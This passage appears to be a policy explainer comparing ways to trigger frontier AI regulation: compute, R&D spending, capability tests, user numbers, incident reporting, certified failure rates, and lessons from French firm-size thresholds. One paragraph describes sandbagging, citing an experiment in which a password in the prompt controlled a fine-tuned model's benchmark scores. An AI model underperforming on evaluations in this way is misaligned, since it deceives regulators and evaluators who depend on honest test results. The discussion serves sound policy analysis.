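| Cost | Computation or money spent on training | Plants need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
| Model | Test results | Limits on lead in children's products |
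| Impact | Number of users, or effects on society | EU rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

The pollution example is a loose fit because emissions are closer to a harm than to a cost. The group's main advice is to start from the law's purpose. Company size suits a law meant to spare start-ups, test results suit one aimed at misuse, and user numbers suit one aimed at large-scale disruption.

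### Testing what the model can do

A law could name a dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws that attackers can exploit, and apply to any model that scores above a set level on a test of it. This trigger would measure the hazard much more directly than training compute does. It would cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, but not a harmless one trained with a great deal.

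The main difficulty with a trigger based on test results is that they come too late for duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it may be impossible to determine a half-trained model's abilities, and that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

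Cost is also a problem, because every developer would have to test its models to find out whether the law applied, even a start-up whose models are far below the threshold. Most developers can see at once that they are far below a compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since a company that never looks will not find any. Legislators could make testing compulsory, but they would then need another trigger to decide who has to test.

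A developer could also make its model score low on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment that fine-tuned language models so that a password in the prompt controlled their scores on a benchmark. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions during official tests. A less drastic method is to choose only benchmarks on which the model does badly. Regulators could respond by running their own tests with unpublished questions, although a model with a hidden password might still score low on them.

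Even an honest score may be unreliable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that trivial changes in the form of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company instead of the model. In their sample wording, the law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They also suggest a law could count spending on compute alone.

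They argue that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal an efficient training method, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. A rule about large models would not cover these risks. A company-based rule also avoids disputes about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on what it has found in any of its models.

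The trigger would have better handled the problem that Anthropic's figures revealed. Ball and Ramakrishnan had already pointed to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that was probably trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations but still beat many larger models at coding.

It would also cover the invented Company A from the previous section, which has one of the world's best models but no duties under SB 53, if salaries, experiments and other models brought its AI spending above $1 billion. Company B, the start-up with a model of 3 × 10^26 operations, might not be covered, because its training run costs about $330 million at the chip prices assumed earlier.

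A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has dealt with this tactic before. Banking regulators, for example, look for common control, and American labour law can treat linked firms as a single employer. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to notice.

They have more trouble with dangerous models that are no longer at the frontier. If better algorithms let a small company match today's best model for a few million dollars, a spending threshold will not cover that company. They admit they have no very good answer to this, though they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The California group cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a hugely influential model despite its small size.

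Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind all frontier developers, and reports that the US executive branch is considering one. Such an organisation would still need a test for who counts as a frontier developer.

### Counting users and accidents

The threshold of 45 million users in the table comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. Reach plays a smaller role in the AI Act, where having 10,000 registered business users can help the Commission justify designating a model.

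Many harms grow with use. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice about medicines is a greater danger with 50 million users than with 500. But a company can count its users only after release, and the developer of a downloadable model may never know how many people use it. The number of users hardly matters for the worst kinds of misuse, because a single person with a pathogen could cause catastrophic harm.

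Accidents are another measure of impact. A duty to report them requires little of a developer until something goes wrong, and regulators can learn from the reports about harms that nobody predicted. The California group recommends starting with a short list of reportable harms, because long lists in other fields have sometimes made the important reports hard to find. It would require developers to report and let users do so voluntarily.

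An accident is a poor trigger for heavier duties, however, because the harm has already happened and a company that expects new obligations after each report has a reason not to report. The group cites evidence of low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. American aviation keeps some reports confidential to encourage people to make them.

### Certifying a failure rate

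In aircraft, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Levy and Perl want AI law to set similar numerical limits. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that its system complies.

They illustrate the method with a car camera that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. The tester takes a photograph that the system classifies correctly and makes many copies with random glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the probability that a wrong answer wins. The tester repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds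 a margin for sampling error. Finally, the tester weights each condition by how often drivers meet it:

total risk ≈ sum of (frequency of condition × failure rate in that condition) ≤ δ.

The method does not require access to the model's internals, and outsiders can repeat it. It also makes the authority state publicly how much risk it accepts, which the AI Act never does.

Levy and Perl acknowledge serious limits. The bell curve often fails to appear when testers add typing errors to a language model's input, and without the curve the method gives no formal guarantee. A certificate also doesn't cover conditions outside the tested range, such as an untested kind of weather.

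The aviation figure would also be impractical to test. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality for the sampling margin, which requires about ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples for a margin of t, where α is the accepted chance of error. With t at one in a billion and α at 1%, the tester needs 2.3 × 10^18 photographs, even if the hourly limit is treated as a limit per photograph. At a billion photographs a second, the test would take 73 years. A limit of one in a thousand needs only 2.3 million photographs, but most buyers would consider that failure rate too high for brakes.

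A certificate can show whether a system is safe enough to sell, but legislators still have to set the trigger by deciding which systems need one.

### French firms with 49 employees

Whichever fact triggers a law, companies close to triggering it may change their behaviour. There is little evidence on how AI developers respond, but economists have studied French employment law closely. During the years they examined, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties.

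Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax data on about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007 and focused on some 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls in a regular pattern as size increases, so they could estimate how many firms of each size there would have been without the duties. They found too many firms just below 50 employees and too few just above. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

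They calculated from the size of this distortion that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

Many of these firms were probably larger than they claimed. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated each firm's workforce from payroll records, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees on their tax forms jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Errors on the tax form carried no tax penalty, but errors in the payroll records could bring heavy fines.

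Under-reporting worked because unions and employees often had only the declared headcount to rely on. The share of firms with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% once that headcount passed 49.

Garicano and colleagues considered misreporting and doubted that it explained much. The later analysis is more convincing because it applies the tax form's definition of the workforce to the payroll records. The estimate of 3.4% of GDP is therefore probably too high, since it is based on the assumption that firms obeyed the rules and really stayed small. A companion paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), finds signs that the threshold had only limited effects on firms' growth.

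AI developers also calculate the figure that determines their duties, and outsiders rarely check it. The French evidence suggests that a developer just above a compute threshold might be more likely to look for a favourable way of counting than to train a weaker model. The comparison is limited because a developer that trains a weaker model may lose its customers to a competitor, whereas a manufacturer loses little by hiring nobody for a year. There are also too few frontier developers for a spike to show up in statistics.

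Legislators could copy the use of payroll records. These exposed the under-reporting because employers kept them for another purpose and risked fines for errors. Invoices for chips and electricity could provide a similar check on training compute.

### Repairing a procedural trigger

Legislators can keep a simple trigger and add a power to designate systems that it misses, as the EU has done for models below 10^25 operations. To use this power, the regulator must learn that such a system exists and then spend scarce staff time justifying the designation. The power also needs published criteria. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria", so developers cannot know in advance what would get a model blocked.

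Another repair is to judge an arrangement by what it does instead of how a company describes it, as the European court did with SCHUFA's credit scores. Yew and colleagues want EU lawmakers to apply this idea to the AI Act, so that a system would remain covered even if its provider placed a person or a layer of ordinary software between the AI and the people it affects. Such tests make avoision harder, but a company may run an arrangement for years before learning how a court sees it.

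For exemptions, Yew and colleagues recommend technical standards that specify what a developer must publish to count as open-source. To stop firms from choosing a category with lighter rules, they suggest independent risk assessments and standards for which benchmarks to use and how to count compute when training is spread over many devices.

Harmonised standards are poorly suited to some of this because they do not decide whether a requirement applies. Guidelines or amendments are better suited to settling that, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines have since dealt with open-source licences and much of the counting. Independent assessment would address self-classification more directly, but Yew and colleagues note that the AI Act limits it for now because certifiers lack experience.

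A fixed revision date keeps legislators from forgetting to update a threshold. Even yearly revision may be too slow for a compute threshold, given how fast algorithms improve. Legislators could write a yearly reduction into the law, but the set amount would be wrong whenever progress sped up or slowed down.

Public registers help where companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them. The EU already requires providers to register systems that they exempt from the high-risk rules. New York could require the same of employers that use scoring software but consider themselves outside its hiring law, and ask them to state how much weight they give the score. Researchers could then distinguish these employers from those that don't use such software. Some employers would fail to register, but an inspector could prove that more easily than prove that an employer had misjudged the score's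 weight.

### Joining two triggers with "or"

SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on companies that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law could instead apply to anyone who meets either of two tests. The table compares the two approaches for four invented systems, using thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $1 billion in yearly AI R&D spending.

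| System | Training operations | Developer's yearly AI R&D | Dangerous? | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose model | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| Equally capable but more efficient model | 7 × 10^25 | $8 billion | Yes | Coverage gap | Covered |
| Weather model from a public institute | 2 × 10^26 | $400 million | No | Not covered | Over-inclusion |
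| Small model adapted to design toxins | 10^22 | $2 million | Yes | Coverage gap | Coverage gap |

Changing "and" to "or" closes one coverage gap but also brings in one harmless system. The toxin model is still not covered, because both tests measure scale. Covering it would take a test for that specific ability or a power to designate models. "Or" also leaves less room for avoision, since a developer has to stay below both thresholds to escape the rule.

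The better choice depends on the duty. If the weather institute only has to notify a regulator, the mistake creates a little paperwork, so "or" makes sense. If it has to pay for months of outside testing, the mistake is much more expensive, and "and" may be worth the extra gaps.

A law could therefore require notification when a model meets any of the conditions, impose the expensive duties automatically only when it meets all of them, and let the regulator designate models in between. The developer of the efficient model would have to notify the regulator, which could then examine the model and decide whether it needed the full duties.
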